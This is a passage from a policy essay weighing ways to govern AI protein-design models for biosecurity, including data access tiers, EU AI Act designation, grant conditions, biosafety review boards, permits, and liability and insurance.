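If Europe adopted the proposed data controls, the university could publish as planned, because all the data already existed. But if the group wanted to improve the model by measuring how changes to a human virus affected the virus's behaviour, the lead scientist would have to classify those measurements before starting. At level 3 or 4, the data would stay in a secure system, and the new version of the model might have to stay there too. The group could still publish the original version.

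Under managed access, the model would probably be at level 2. Anyone could use it online, but people who wanted the weights would have to register and show that they belonged to a suitable institution or group. This would require little of users, but the university would need to set up a service and find someone to run it. If later experiments showed that the model could design working proteins very different from natural ones, NTI's criteria could put it at a higher level. People who had already downloaded the weights would still have their copies.

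Under an amended Article 51, lawyers would first have to settle whether the research exemption still applied after publication. If it did, the university would have no new duties. Otherwise, the Commission could designate the model as posing a systemic risk, but only with evidence that it met the criteria. The university would then have to assess and reduce the risks, which might require specialists it does not employ. An ordinary protein model would probably never be designated, and the Commission might not learn of a dangerous one until after its release.

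### Conditions on grants

Funders can act without a new law. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend making compliance with biosafety and biosecurity rules a condition of federal research funding, within a single legal framework for high-risk biology. NTI prefers that funders offer developers free or cheap computing as an incentive to manage access properly. A grant condition could apply to a design or dataset before anyone makes an organism, which would correct the main weakness of the July 2026 policy for federally funded work.

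Bloomfield and colleagues would also let NIH introduce a first version of their data rules if Congress was slow to act. NIH has helped develop research safeguards before. It pioneered the review of human-subject research at its own hospital, and in the 1970s an expert panel at the agency worked with leading geneticists on safety guidelines for genetic engineering.

Private companies would remain outside such rules. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose tax credits and preferences in government purchasing to give firms a reason to comply even if they never apply for a grant. A funder such as NIH may also be a poor judge of the research it pays for because it wants its projects to succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that oversight should come from someone who neither funds the scientists nor acts as their adversary.

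### Review boards and permits

Extending the work of existing institutional biosafety committees to cover AI designs might be easier than creating a new regulator. NIH's current guidelines assume that a scientist has chosen each genetic change, so a committee can assess the planned organism. An AI model may instead generate the changes, drawing on anything in its training data. Pannu therefore wants NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review the designs. Review just before synthesis would be practical because the team would have chosen only a few designs to make, but it would miss designs that the team published without making.

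Moulange and colleagues also suggested extending dual-use review to laboratory experiments that produce data for training high-risk models. A committee could examine such an experiment before it began, even if the experiment itself was safe. Neither change would cover companies that have no duty to maintain a committee, unless a law imposed that duty.

Governments already require permission for several kinds of research long before a product exists. The most familiar is research on people, which a review board considers before the researchers recruit anyone. Recruitment is a clear trigger for review, and the board has identifiable people to protect. Most universities comply because they depend on public money. But board members must regularly judge the risks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise, and researchers can find it hard to appeal their decisions.

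Animal research has a stricter system in Europe. Under EU law, a public authority must authorise a project before it starts, and normally has 40 working days to decide. Britain requires separate licences for the establishment, the project and the person who carries out the procedures. Prior approval is workable because scientists can describe the procedures and the likely suffering in advance, and inspectors can visit the animals. The deadline gives researchers some protection against indefinite delay.

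Britain's rules on genetically modified microorganisms sort work into four classes by risk. A laboratory doing the safest work mainly has to notify the regulator of its premises, while one doing the most dangerous work must wait for consent. A similar system for AI could leave nearly all biological models alone if officials could classify them as reliably as they classify microbes.

American permits often also limit the scale of an activity. A company that wants to test a new chemical on a small market before full production can apply to the EPA for an exemption from the usual notice. As Stix and colleagues explain, the company must show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity of the chemical and the maximum number of people who may receive it or be exposed to it. Registration to hold a listed pathogen requires plans for security, biosafety and incident response.

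The comparison between animal research and software fails once a model is public. People can copy the model any number of times and may use it for purposes its developer never listed. Inspectors can close an animal house, but they can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Permits would therefore suit sensitive data in a secure system, or a model that people use only online, much better than open release. Reviewers of AI research would also get less feedback than animal inspectors, who can see whether an experiment caused more suffering than expected. Someone who restricts a protein model may never learn whether the decision prevented any harm.

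### Liability and insurance

Liability gives people a reason to be careful because they may have to pay for harm they cause, and an insurer can charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October 2026, asks how liability would apply when several organisations contribute to one project. A developer understands its model's abilities, a researcher understands the project's purpose, and a laboratory decides how to run the experiment. An infection could also spread to several countries before anyone identified its source, leaving it unclear which courts and insurance policies applied.

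Open-source developers present a particular problem because nearly all their licences disclaim liability for misuse. Moulange and colleagues describe a compromise that would make people who release a model's weights liable only if catastrophic damage occurred. This would spare most developers from lawsuits over minor harms, though a cautious university might still stop publishing useful models. The Belfer Center's report proposes shielding organisations from some liability if they arrange independent audits, test their systems thoroughly and screen DNA sequences. This would reward precautions, but it would also protect careless developers if the required precautions were weak.

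Liability could apply to both private and public research before there is a product. However, liability alone would not bring earlier oversight, because a court examines the work only after it has caused harm. An insurer could examine the work earlier, but would have no power to stop it unless the law made insurance compulsory.

The threat of a lawsuit is also weakest for the worst disasters. A pandemic could cost far more than a university or start-up owns, so the organisation would never pay for most of the damage. Lawyers might be unable to show which model had contributed, and someone who intends an attack is unlikely to worry about being sued. Liability is better suited to laboratory accidents, where investigators can often identify the laboratory and its mistakes. Compulsory insurance for high-risk experiments could add an outside check before the work began, but insurers would have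 few past accidents to base prices on, and small laboratories might struggle to afford it.
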